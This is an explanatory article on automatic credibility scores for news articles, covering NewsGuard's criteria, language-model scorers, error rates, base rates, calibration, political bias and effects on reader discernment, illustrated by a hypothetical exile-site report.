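# Automatic Credibility Scores for News Articles: What Readers Should Be Told and What Can Go Wrong

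## What an automatic credibility score is and who shows one

A credibility score is a number, grade or label indicating how far a reader can trust a piece of news or its source. The score is automatic when software produces it. Browser extensions, news apps, platforms and some news sites show such scores beside links, headlines or articles, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Human reviewers produce many of the best-known ratings, which software only displays, and these can look the same as automatic scores.

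Suppose a reader opens a report, on a news site run by exiles, that police arrested forty people at a march in the capital of their home country. The report has no byline because the reporter still lives in that country, and it quotes two unnamed witnesses. A badge in the corner of the browser shows a credibility score of 62.

The reader cannot tell whether the 62 applies to this report, its headline or everything the site publishes, or whether a person or a program produced it. It could be points on a checklist or a probability, and it could concern truth, professional conduct or politics. The badge also doesn't show how often such scores are wrong. Finding that out requires comparing them with reference ratings, the human judgements developers use to train or check an automatic score.

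Reading about a tool may clarify what its score measures. Brygider promises a score for any article the reader opens with the browser extension *Noozee*, but explains in the same listing that the software compares only the headline with an outside data service. Such a listing is a form of disclosure, which is the information readers are given about the scoring system, including its maker, method, purpose, errors and limits. An explanation is narrower and gives the reasons for one score, for instance that two of an article's five claims have no source.

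### Claims, articles, outlets and journalists

Some tools rate a single claim. *FakeCheck*, for example, scores whatever text the user highlights, which may be one sentence. An article-level score covers one article, and software computes it from the article's text, claims or sources. An outlet-level rating applies to everything a publication publishes. A few services rate journalists. Marabunta's *Trustrating* displays ratings that the user, rather than an AI, gives to news sites and individual authors, and the start-up Objection scores reporters.

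For the report on the march, an outlet-level rating would reflect the site's record and nothing about the arrests. Truespire Systems promotes its *PRUUF Score*, an extension that rates individual articles, on the grounds that a careful piece in a partisan outlet should score well and a sloppy one in a respected outlet should not. In practice, an article's score can still depend on its outlet. The Factual, an earlier service that graded articles automatically, listed "site quality" among the reasons for a grade. The Factual's *How It Works* ties that quality to the scores of the site's past articles, so part of each article's grade came from other articles on the same site.

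People also confuse accuracy, adherence to journalistic standards and political leaning. Suppose court records later confirm the forty arrests. The report was accurate, but it was weak on standards, since a reader could check neither the author nor the witnesses, and it leaned towards the opposition, which the site openly supports. A low mark for transparency would be fair, but a reader who mistook it for a mark on accuracy would disbelieve a true report. A signed, neutrally worded agency story can also contain a false figure, correctly attributed to a police spokesman who is lying.

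Some labels describe political leaning rather than whether an article is true. AllSides rates leaning by combining reviews by trained experts with surveys in which people rate content without knowing its source. The Los Angeles Times used its Insights feature to put machine-generated viewpoint labels on its own opinion pieces. The Factual showed an outlet's leaning next to the grade but didn't use it to calculate the grade.

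### NewsGuard's ratings: human judgement, delivered by software

NewsGuard, an American company that has rated news sites since 2018, produces the clearest example of a human-made score. Its journalists judge each site on nine pass-fail criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, assigns points as follows.

| Criterion, in brief | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
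| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 |
| Named editors and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Named authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A score of this type measures a site's conduct, and accuracy is only part of that, so the weights allow a site that publishes nothing false to score lower than one that publishes falsehoods. A site that published nothing false but failed the criteria on corrections, opinion, ownership, advertising, editors and authors would get 50, in the band NewsGuard labels "Proceed with Caution" (40 to 59). A site that failed the two heaviest criteria, for publishing falsehoods and for irresponsible reporting, and passed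 the rest would get 60 and the label "Credible with Exceptions" (60 to 74). Such clear-cut cases are probably rare, because a site that publishes falsehoods tends to fail on corrections or headlines too.

The exile site would lose five points for withholding its authors' names. Otherwise highly professional sites in places where journalists may be in danger score 95 when they might have scored 100, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of its system.

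For each rating, an analyst writes a "Nutrition Label" that explains how the site did on every criterion. If the site seems likely to fail one, the analyst asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label and the rating. Satire sites and platforms for user posts get a description but no score. For years, readers first saw a green mark for scores of 60 or above and a red mark for lower scores, which made sites at 59 and 60 look like opposites. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the exact score would replace the colours.

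People decide NewsGuard's scores, and software displays them. The company's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month and covers more than 13,000 sites, shows a site's score next to links in search results and social media feeds. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) extended it to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite in their answers. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the reader sees a score of 15 out of 100. That score is for TASS as a whole, and nobody has assessed the cited article.

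A month later, on June 23, NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers questions about the news using only some 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources the company has rated. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that by September it was also on sale in five European countries, at €8 a month compared with $6 in the United States. NewsGuard excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is operated by a hostile foreign adversary, or scores below 60. The separate rule on false claims matters because a site could fail both of the most heavily weighted criteria and still score 60. The chatbot also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that the company's journalists have debunked.

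Steven Brill, the company's co-founder, told McPhee (2026) in *What I've learned* that the catalogue keeps the chatbot from repeating those claims, "so we don't hallucinate". That overstates the protection, because a language model with a list of known falsehoods and a list of decent sources can still misreport a sound article.

The sales argument depends on other chatbots doing badly, and the evidence for that is mixed. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 28.79% of the time in May 2026, when it tested ten, and 35% in June, when it tested eleven. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published that August, general-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote its 30 questions, based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and NPR analysed the answers itself with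 the help of NewsGuard's fact-checks. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, which is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as true of chatbots in general.

### How software makes a score

The older automatic method is to train a classifier. Developers collect texts that people have labelled, turn each text into measurable features such as word choice or headline style, and fit a statistical model that separates the labelled groups. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) did this for clickbait and reached an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were clickbait with the share of all clickbait that the model caught. The ClickGuard extension shows the reader the likelihood, as a percentage, that an article is clickbait. Style is a reasonable guide to clickbait but a poor guide to truth. A classifier that works from wording alone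 would give the march report the same mark whether police had arrested forty people or four hundred. The method's advantages are speed and privacy. *News Credibility Analyzer*, which combines lists of sites, pattern matching and small models, runs inside the browser in under 50 milliseconds and sends no data out.

Newer tools pass the article to a large language model. Without web search, the model can use only the article's text and what it learned in training. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of six models working this way, which rated 30 articles from public service broadcasters for comparison with human experts. With search, the software can look for evidence about events that happened after the model was trained. PRUUF checks claims on the live web, combines eight weighted criteria into one score out of 100, and marks claims it cannot settle as unverified. *NewsScan*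 shows analyses from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash side by side, each with reasons and quotations.

Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) give the fullest account of how such a tool works. Their browser extension, Aletheia, rates claims that the user enters, not articles. It runs on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 condenses the input to one key claim and writes a Google query. The software takes the top ten results and drops any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites. GPT-4 then labels each remaining result as supporting, refuting or unrelated and, in a further call, combines these labels into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence from 0 to 100. If confidence is below 50 or there is too little evidence, the search starts again with a new query, for up to three rounds. The whole process takes 8 to 17 seconds.

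Aletheia relied mostly on search to tell real claims from fake ones. When Sallami and Aïmeur switched search off, the system recognised 56% of real claims and 57% of fake ones in a set from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, hardly better than chance. They also had 250 people rate the extension, which scored 83.4 out of 100 for usability and 3.96 out of 5 for trust. They did not test whether people judged news better with Aletheia than without it.

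Many credibility scores combine human and machine judgement. At Ad Fontes Media, teams of three analysts, one each from the left, right and centre, scored 70,000 pieces of news, and the company used these scores to train models that now rate new articles. According to its *Methodology*, the company builds its outlet ratings from scores for individual articles and episodes. Ground News, an app that groups coverage of the same event, uses ratings from other organisations. *The Business of Balance* (2025), from the Columbia Journalism Review, traced the app's "factuality" labels to Ad Fontes and to Media Bias/Fact Check, which uses human fact-checkers. The labels rate whole outlets and draw on both human and software judgements.

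### What readers use now

Ground News had just under eight million visits in July 2025. The purely automatic tools that score individual articles are numerous but much smaller. In September 2026, the Firefox listing for PRUUF showed one user and the Chrome listing for NewsScan showed seven. Infoscore, from Paris, returns a trust score for any article URL. *TruthAI* scores an article from 0 to 100 and also reports its bias. Sallami and Aïmeur compared eleven earlier extensions, only two of which had published user studies, with 27 and 16 participants. They also wrote that none of the eleven used a large language model, but that is out of date.

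The tools differ a good deal in tone. FakeCheck gives verdicts from "credible" to "false". LogicLens' *Reasoning Checker for the Web* marks loaded language and weak arguments in the text, and ReporterLens' *Analyze any news article beyond the headline* breaks an article down into sourcing, evidence and framing. The last two are closer to assistive framing, which presents a score as an aid to the reader's own judgement rather than as a verdict.

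### Words for errors and for readers' reactions

A flag marks an article as unreliable because its score fell below a threshold chosen by the operator. A false alarm is a flag on a reliable article, and a miss is an unreliable article that gets no flag. Aletheia's PolitiFact results show both kinds of error, though for claims rather than articles. The system correctly identified 86% of 399 real claims and 83% of 345 fake ones, which means about 56 false alarms and 59 misses. When the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the same design produced about 4 false alarms and 141 misses, but a reader would see the same badge with either model.

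The base rate is the share of unreliable articles among all those scored. In the PolitiFact set, 46% of the claims were fake, far more than in most people's news. If an article-level tool made errors at Aletheia's rates on 1,000 articles, 100 of them unreliable, it would flag 83 of the unreliable articles and 126 of the 900 reliable ones, so three in five flags would be wrong. If 500 of the articles were unreliable, only about one flag in seven would be wrong. Base rates also help in checking published results. Sallami and Aïmeur's figures for LIAR, a larger set, cannot all be right for the sample they describe, because one implies that about 1,650 fake claims passed as real and another allows at most about 460.

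Discernment measures how well a reader tells true from false. It is the share of true items they believe minus the share of false items they believe. Someone who believes eight of ten true stories and three of ten false ones has a discernment of 50 percentage points. If warnings lead that person to believe only five of the true stories and none of the false ones, their discernment is still 50 points, so they have become more suspicious but no more discerning.

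Over-reliance means following the score when it is wrong, such as dismissing the accurate march report because it scored 62. Under-reliance means ignoring the score when it is right.

### Who has a stake

Readers want help judging what is true in the news, and many need it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of US adults got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, and only 24% of them found it easy to tell what is true.

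Ratings can help or hurt the reputations of publishers and journalists, who may never have asked to be rated. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, announced its perfect NewsGuard score as good news. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, attacked Ad Fontes for giving "The Ben Shapiro Show" a reliability score of 24.61 and the Washington Post 38.37. Ratings can also change what publishers do. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of these changes improved the journalism, but others may only have added information about the site, since a site can gain 7.5 points by disclosing its owner.

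The companies that operate credibility scores have commercial interests. CJR noted that Ground News keeps its factuality ratings behind a paywall, so most of its readers see only ratings of political leaning. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists technology platforms, AI providers and advertising companies among the firm's customers, and its influence has drawn it into a dispute with the US government. NewsGuard also splits revenue from its chatbot equally with the publishers the chatbot cites, and some of them market the service for a share of subscriptions, so the company now does business with outlets it scores. Battelle (2026), in *How Can You Trust the News?*, found the chatbot "super useful" on launch day, and disclosed in a footnote that he holds advisory shares in the company.

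## Deciding what the score measures and how often it is wrong

A company that sells credibility scores has an incentive to advertise a single flattering figure, such as "90% accurate". But a reader who sees a flagged article needs to know the chance that it really is unreliable, which can be far lower than 90%.

A hypothetical scorer catches 90% of unreliable articles and clears 90% of reliable ones. Its users open 1,000 articles, of which 50 are unreliable, a base rate of 5%. The scorer flags 45 of the unreliable articles and 95 of the 950 reliable ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. The advertised 90% is still true, because the scorer judges 900 of the 1,000 articles correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 95%.

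The same scorer looks much better if 20% of the articles are unreliable.

| Per 1,000 articles | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable articles | 50 | 200 |
| Unreliable articles flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| All flags | 140 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 69% |
| Share of unflagged articles that are unreliable | 0.6% | 2.7% |

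The scorer flags 90% of unreliable articles and 10% of reliable ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an article is unreliable by nine, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, which means 32% of flags are right. At 20%, they rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and 69% of flags are right. For someone who reads only careful newspapers and meets one unreliable article in a hundred, about 8% of flags would be right.

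The calculations can't be interpreted until someone has decided what "unreliable" means and who judges it. A developer should therefore first state what quality the score measures, then choose reference ratings, test the scorer on articles like those readers will see, report the errors by group, and finally set a rule for when to give no score.

### Stating the quality

"Credible" is too vague to test, so the scorer needs a definition narrow enough that two people applying it to the same article will usually agree. For the example scorer, an article is unreliable if at least one of its main factual claims is false. Under that definition, the exile site's report on the march passes if police did arrest forty people, whether or not it meets professional standards.

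Researchers blur such differences too, often because they have to use whatever ratings exist. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) treats ratings of factual reporting, trustworthiness and quality as a single measure, credibility, because its sources measured different things. That is tolerable in research that explains it, but not on a badge where the reader sees only a number.

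### Choosing the reference ratings

Having people rate individual articles is slow and expensive, so developers often use ratings of whole outlets instead. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a large collection of news articles for research on misinformation, is an early example. It took its labels from eight sites that assess news sources, so each article carries its outlet's label.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that using outlet ratings to score articles assumes everything an outlet publishes is equally good, which is rarely if ever true. For instance, low-rated sites often republish sound reports from the Associated Press.

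Suppose a low-rated site has 100 articles in the training data, 60 of them accurate agency reports and 40 with false claims. Outlet labels mark all 100 as unreliable, so 60 labels are wrong. A classifier trained on them can do well by learning to recognise the site's style. If the test data use the same kind of label, flagging accurate reports from the site counts as correct. The developer won't notice the error, because all articles from the same site have the same label.

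Reference ratings of individual articles, such as the Ad Fontes ratings used in *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023), avoid this. A developer who can get only a few hundred of these ratings should have many of them cover good and bad articles from the same outlets.

### The dispute over human ratings

Somebody will object to whichever ratings the developer picks. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, makes the conservative case against NewsGuard. NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as Newsmax, a conservative American broadcaster. Sibarium also recalls that Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". Such objections matter more now because NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI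 companies for training since 2023, so any slant in them could end up in the models.

In reply, the raters point to NewsGuard's fixed criteria and its checks with publishers and senior editors. Researchers who use the ratings tend to accept this. *MurkySky* (2025), which tracks unreliable news on the social network Bluesky, calls the criteria non-partisan, and *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) calls them apolitical.

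Neutral criteria don't rule out bias, since analysts can apply them unevenly. But the China Daily comparison doesn't prove that they did. A checklist that gives points for disclosing ownership and labelling advertisements can put a state newspaper above a commercial broadcaster even if no analyst prefers the newspaper's politics.

Comparing NewsGuard with other raters helps a little. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between them of 0.32 to 0.90, most of them fairly high. A correlation of 1 means that two sets put sites in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. On a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave Newsmax 0.50, Ad Fontes gave it 0.49 and a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.14, so NewsGuard is not alone in rating Newsmax low. The fact-checkers were also harsh on a progressive site, Common Dreams,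 which they gave 0.03 and Media Bias/Fact Check gave 0.75.

This makes it less likely that one company's politics explains its ratings but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a slant that all the raters share. Wenzel Neves and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 27 American outlets with surveys of public trust. The correlation was 0.77 among Independents, 0.72 among Democrats and −0.47 among Republicans, though the last was not statistically significant. In Germany, with 20 outlets, it was 0.86 among people who agree with the mainstream media and about zero among those who reject them. These correlations can't show whether the raters share the outlook of one part of the public or the other part trusts outlets with worse records. A better test would be to have a politically mixed panel check single articles without knowing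 who published them.

Raters who agree on how to rank outlets can still disagree about where "unreliable" begins. When Lin and colleagues applied the equivalent of NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 to other sets of ratings, 80% of the outlets rated by the fact-checkers fell below it, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes, partly because the two groups rated different outlets. But ratings of the same outlet can also differ. Fox News scored 57 from NewsGuard in 2022 and 61 from Ad Fontes on the same scale, so a tool with a cut-off of 60 would flag it only if it used NewsGuard's ratings. Developers should name the set of ratings they use, repeat the test with a second set and publish the outlets on which the two disagree.

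### How closely language models follow human outlet ratings

A language model could replace the human raters. The largest test of this is by Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a rating of each site from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of it. For reference ratings, they used the combined set that Lin and colleagues had built.

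The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with each other's. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from the same descriptions of outlets in their training data. If so, a second model is a poor check on the first, because both will tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models more information, the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. The outlets came from a list split evenly between reliable and unreliable. If only 5% of outlets were unreliable, about 13% of GPT-4o mini's flags would be right, even if it caught 97% of the unreliable outlets.

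Newer work reports much closer agreement. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the ratings given by three open models and those of Media Bias/Fact Check. They tested only 47 outlets, though. All were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, and two of the models mentioned rating organisations in their reasoning, so the models may have remembered the ratings.

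Accuracy figures also need to be compared with the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as giving every outlet the same rating. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave five models only an outlet's name and asked them to rate its factual reporting as low, mixed or high. The best model was right for 56.5% of outlets, while answering "high" every time would have been right for 57.1%. The researchers reached 80.6% by asking GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet and training a simple classifier on the answers.

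Most of these models are now several generations old. Current ones may be more accurate, but a developer can't assume that they are, because Yang and Menczer found that larger models in the same family were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

#### Political leaning

Yang and Menczer measured political bias on 2,683 sites whose US audiences lean left or right. For each site they subtracted the experts' rating from the model's, then compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin. The abstract says all nine did, but GPT-4 and o1-mini are exceptions in the detailed results.

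One line in the instructions could change which sites the models favoured. Every model favoured right-leaning sites when told to identify as a Republican, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told to identify as a Democrat. The models agreed best with the experts when told to identify as an Independent. Whoever writes that line has a good deal of power over the score, but readers who see the badge never see the line.

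Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors. All three models wrongly called reliable outlets unreliable much more often when the outlets leaned right than when they were in the centre or on the left. A slant in NewsGuard's ratings can't easily explain this, because NewsGuard had rated these outlets reliable. The homepage words that the models listed as decisive for unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", which suggests that a tool may penalise outlets for the subjects they cover. Models' accounts of their own decisions are weak evidence, but the possibility is worth checking.

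Both tests measure bias relative to human ratings, so the models' real bias is larger than these figures if those ratings favour the left and smaller if they favour the right.

### When the brand outweighs the text

An article-level score can unintentionally turn back into an outlet-level rating. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about well-known outlets, so if an article includes the outlet's name, what the model learned about that outlet can affect the score.

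Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested this with models that read images. They made screenshots of six neutral articles and changed only the name at the top, using eight outlets from the New York Times to the National Enquirer. They asked the models whether each screenshot showed a credible news source and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In their main model, the probability of "yes" was over 99% with the New York Times name and about 1% with the National Enquirer's. The model's ranking of the eight outlets closely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, although the model rated the Daily Mail too highly.

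Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one well sourced and one full of warning signs. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the text. The bad version still got a "yes" when it carried a respected outlet's name. Changing the named author or the page layout did not outweigh the quality of the text.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for article-level scores, because Liao and Cao asked about the "news source", and the outlet's name is legitimately relevant to that question. A tool should ask about the article's claims, but telling the model to disregard the name may not be enough. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which Liao and Cao cite, tested twelve text-only models and found that preferences for particular sources persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore them.

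The obvious remedy is to remove the outlet's name, as Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) did for 25,141 articles from 300 outlets in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* Their software checked the claims in each article against search results and combined the findings into a factuality rating for the outlet, which matched Media Bias/Fact Check's in 90% of cases. Giving recent articles more weight raised this to 95%, which suggests that outlets change and old ratings become outdated. The eighteen-question method of Mujahid and colleagues, which depends on what the model already knows about an outlet, matched 85% of the ratings for the same outlets. Most of its errors were on 30 outlets that launched after the tested models were released.

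A simple check for an article-level tool is to score every test article twice, with and without the outlet's name, and report how often the flag changes. If it changes often, the tool is largely rating outlets, and readers should be told that.

### Testing on articles like those readers will see

A test made up of old, famous falsehoods overstates a tool's accuracy, because someone has already published the answers. The clearest example is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, late 2025), which tested fifteen models on claims rather than articles. The models had to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact's fact-checkers on about 6,100 claims, using PolitiFact's six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

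DeVerna and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each of the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| What the model had | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge only | about 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.06 higher on average; 0.03 lower for one Gemini model |
| Web search, OpenAI models | 0.35 higher for GPT-4o mini, 0.50 higher for GPT-4o |
| Web search, Google models | lower than without search |
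| Summaries of PolitiFact articles | up to 0.90 |

The scores in the first row are low partly because there are six labels, and calling a "Mostly true" claim "True" counts as an error. In earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it had to choose only between true and false. The Google models almost never cited a web page, so their search seems to have contributed little or nothing.

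The 0.90 needs the most caution. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it, but a model could do very well by copying the label, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the software supplied six summaries, they included the one for the claim in question 98% of the time. Web search gave similar help, as GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The test shows that a model can find and repeat an existing fact-check, which is useful, but it reveals little about a claim that nobody has checked yet, such as the forty arrests on the evening of the march.

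Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources cited by the models with search "Generally Credible", but that these sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The models are old by now, as the newest dates from early 2025.

The test articles should therefore be newer than the model's training data and, where possible, than any published fact-check of the same event. The tool should search only material that was available when the reader would have opened the article. *LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news detection benchmark, accounts for time and includes newer models such as GPT-5.2.

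The mix of articles matters as much as their age. A developer can record, with permission, which articles a sample of users opens in a month, draw 1,000 at random and have people rate them. This gives a base rate as well as error rates. But the 1,000 articles may include only 50 unreliable ones. If the example scorer catches 45 of those 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Adding unreliable articles from elsewhere narrows that range, but the developer then needs to calculate the share of correct flags using the users' base rate, not that of the enlarged test set.

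### Reporting errors by group

An overall error rate can hide a group for which the tool works badly. Suppose 100 of the 950 reliable articles come from small, local or foreign-language outlets, and the example scorer flags 30 of them and 65 of the other 850. The overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, but it is 30% for articles from these outlets and under 8% for the rest.

There are good reasons to expect gaps like this. In Yang and Menczer's study, larger models gave no rating to many little-known sites, while smaller models rated more of them and made more outright mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address. The ratings the models did give, though, were not clearly less accurate for obscure sites than for popular ones. But Mujahid and colleagues found that their models favoured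 popular and American outlets.

Models seem to favor better-known outlets even when they can't have read anything about them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models contradictory facts about invented people and places and attributed them to invented newspapers. All 13 tended to choose the version from the newspaper with the larger circulation. But in the work of Loru and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 listed "local news" as a sign of reliability, which may benefit real local newspapers and perhaps also fake ones.

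There is little evidence on languages other than English. Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked models about outlets in both English and German, and the models failed to give a usable answer more often in German. But their ratings of German outlets agreed with the experts' at least as well as their ratings of American outlets did. German is one of the best-covered languages on the web, so this result doesn't show that the models would work as well for an exile newsroom that publishes in Tigrinya or Uyghur. A tool should not score articles in a language it hasn't been tested in.

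The report should give the rates of false alarms and misses separately for groups such as outlet size, language, country, topic and political leaning, with the number of articles behind each rate. If the test set has only ten unreliable articles in a language and the score catches nine, the true detection rate could still be barely more than half, so the developer should collect more of these articles before publishing a figure.

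### Calibration

Many tools show a percentage, and readers will take it as a probability. Such a score is calibrated if it matches how often articles are reliable. Of 200 articles scored "70% likely to be reliable", about 140 should be reliable. To check this, the developer sorts the test articles into bands by score and counts the reliable ones in each band.

The example scorer would be miscalibrated if it put "90% certain" on every flag. With the same software and the same flag, the calibrated figure is 32% for readers whose news has a base rate of 5% and 69% for readers whose news has a base rate of 20%. A developer therefore has to check calibration for each group of users, and again when the news changes, for instance before an election.

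A calibrated score can still be useless. If 5% of articles are unreliable, a tool that labelled every article "95% likely to be reliable" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help readers tell reliable articles from unreliable ones. Rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, so a model that ranked outlets exactly as experts do but rated each one 30 points too low would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the experts' ratings.

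Points on a checklist, such as NewsGuard's, are not probabilities, so this test doesn't apply to them. If a developer trains software on such points and displays the result with a percent sign, readers may mistake it for a probability. The confidence figures that language models give for their own answers, like the one in Aletheia, need the same test before anyone treats them as probabilities.

### Whether rewording changes the score

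Small changes to the wording of the article or of the instructions to the model can alter a score, by an amount that depends on the model and the change. Wenzel Neves and colleagues tried two phrasings of their question, in two languages, and found little effect on accuracy. But the answers varied even when the question stayed the same. Over ten identical requests, with the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness, the share of answers that matched the most common one ranged from 98% for the most consistent model to 87% for the least consistent.

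The models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse that preference. A tool that counts search results could likewise rate a false report as credible when many sites copy it.

These shifts do the most harm near the cut-off, where a change of a few points adds or removes a flag. The developer should have people reword a sample of test articles without changing the facts, score both versions and report how many flags change.

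### Setting a rule for giving no score

Some articles should get no score because the tool has too little information to judge them. The developer has to write the rule for withholding scores in advance and test it with the rest of the tool. For the example scorer, the rule might withhold a score from satire and opinion, articles in untested languages, articles whose main claim only one source has reported, and articles that the software flags on some runs but not others. The march report would probably get no score on its first evening.

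The software around the language model should apply the rule, because leaving the decision to the model is risky. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their test with "Can't be answered" as an option. This was the right choice, since nothing in the material showed which of the two contradictory facts was true. Most models still usually chose one of the facts. One version of Qwen2.5 assigned "Can't be answered" a probability of 59%, and the largest OLMo-2 model assigned it 0.2%.

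Withholding scores has drawbacks, which the developer should publish. Suppose the example scorer, at a base rate of 5%, withholds the 200 scores that are least certain. Ten of those 200 articles are unreliable, and the scorer would have flagged eight of them, along with 60 of the 190 reliable ones. It now flags 72 of the remaining 800 articles, 37 of them correctly. The share of flags that are correct rises from 32% to 51%, and false alarms fall from 95 to 35. However, readers get no warning about the eight unreliable articles that would have been flagged, and a fifth of all articles carry no score, which some readers may take as a judgement. If most of the 200 articles come from small or foreign-language outlets, the developer should report that too.

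## What a wrong or undecided score does to a reader's beliefs

A false alarm on the march report does a lot of harm if readers believe the badge, but little if they ignore it. Error rates don't measure how readers respond, so researchers have shown people news with correct, mistaken and undecided verdicts and measured what they believed afterwards. Most of these experiments used headlines and worded verdicts such as "false" or "unverifiable", so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a score of 62 on a full article.

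### A fact-checker that caught false headlines but didn't help readers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. Half were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it on social media. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact check by ChatGPT under every headline, some could click to reveal that fact check, and some saw fact checks written by people.

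The ChatGPT checks came from GPT-3.5 in January 2023. For each headline, the researchers asked it once, as a curious user might, whether the claim was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave unsure answers on the other two. It did far worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and giving unsure answers on 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, counts "unsure" as wrong, which gives the model an accuracy of 52%.

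Discernment was about 39 percentage points among people who saw only the headlines and 4.5 points lower among those who saw every ChatGPT check. The difference was not statistically significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 points to a gain of about one. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the checks made readers worse overall at telling true from false, but it makes a substantial benefit very unlikely. The human checks raised discernment by 18 points. They also raised sharing discernment, the same measure applied to what people would share, by 9 points, while the ChatGPT checks left it almost unchanged.

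### Which verdicts did the damage

The change in discernment is the average change in belief in true headlines minus the average change in belief in false ones. Each average depends on how often the model gives each verdict and how much that verdict changes readers' belief. Only two kinds of verdict had a statistically significant effect, and both made readers' beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when its verdict was "unsure".

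ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false, which lowered discernment by 4/20 × 12.75, or 2.55 points. It was unsure about two of the 20 false headlines, which lowered discernment by another 2/20 × 9.12, or 0.91 points. Together these account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop. The remaining point is the net result of small changes on the other 34 headlines. Because the whole drop could be due to chance, this breakdown is only a rough guide to where it came from.

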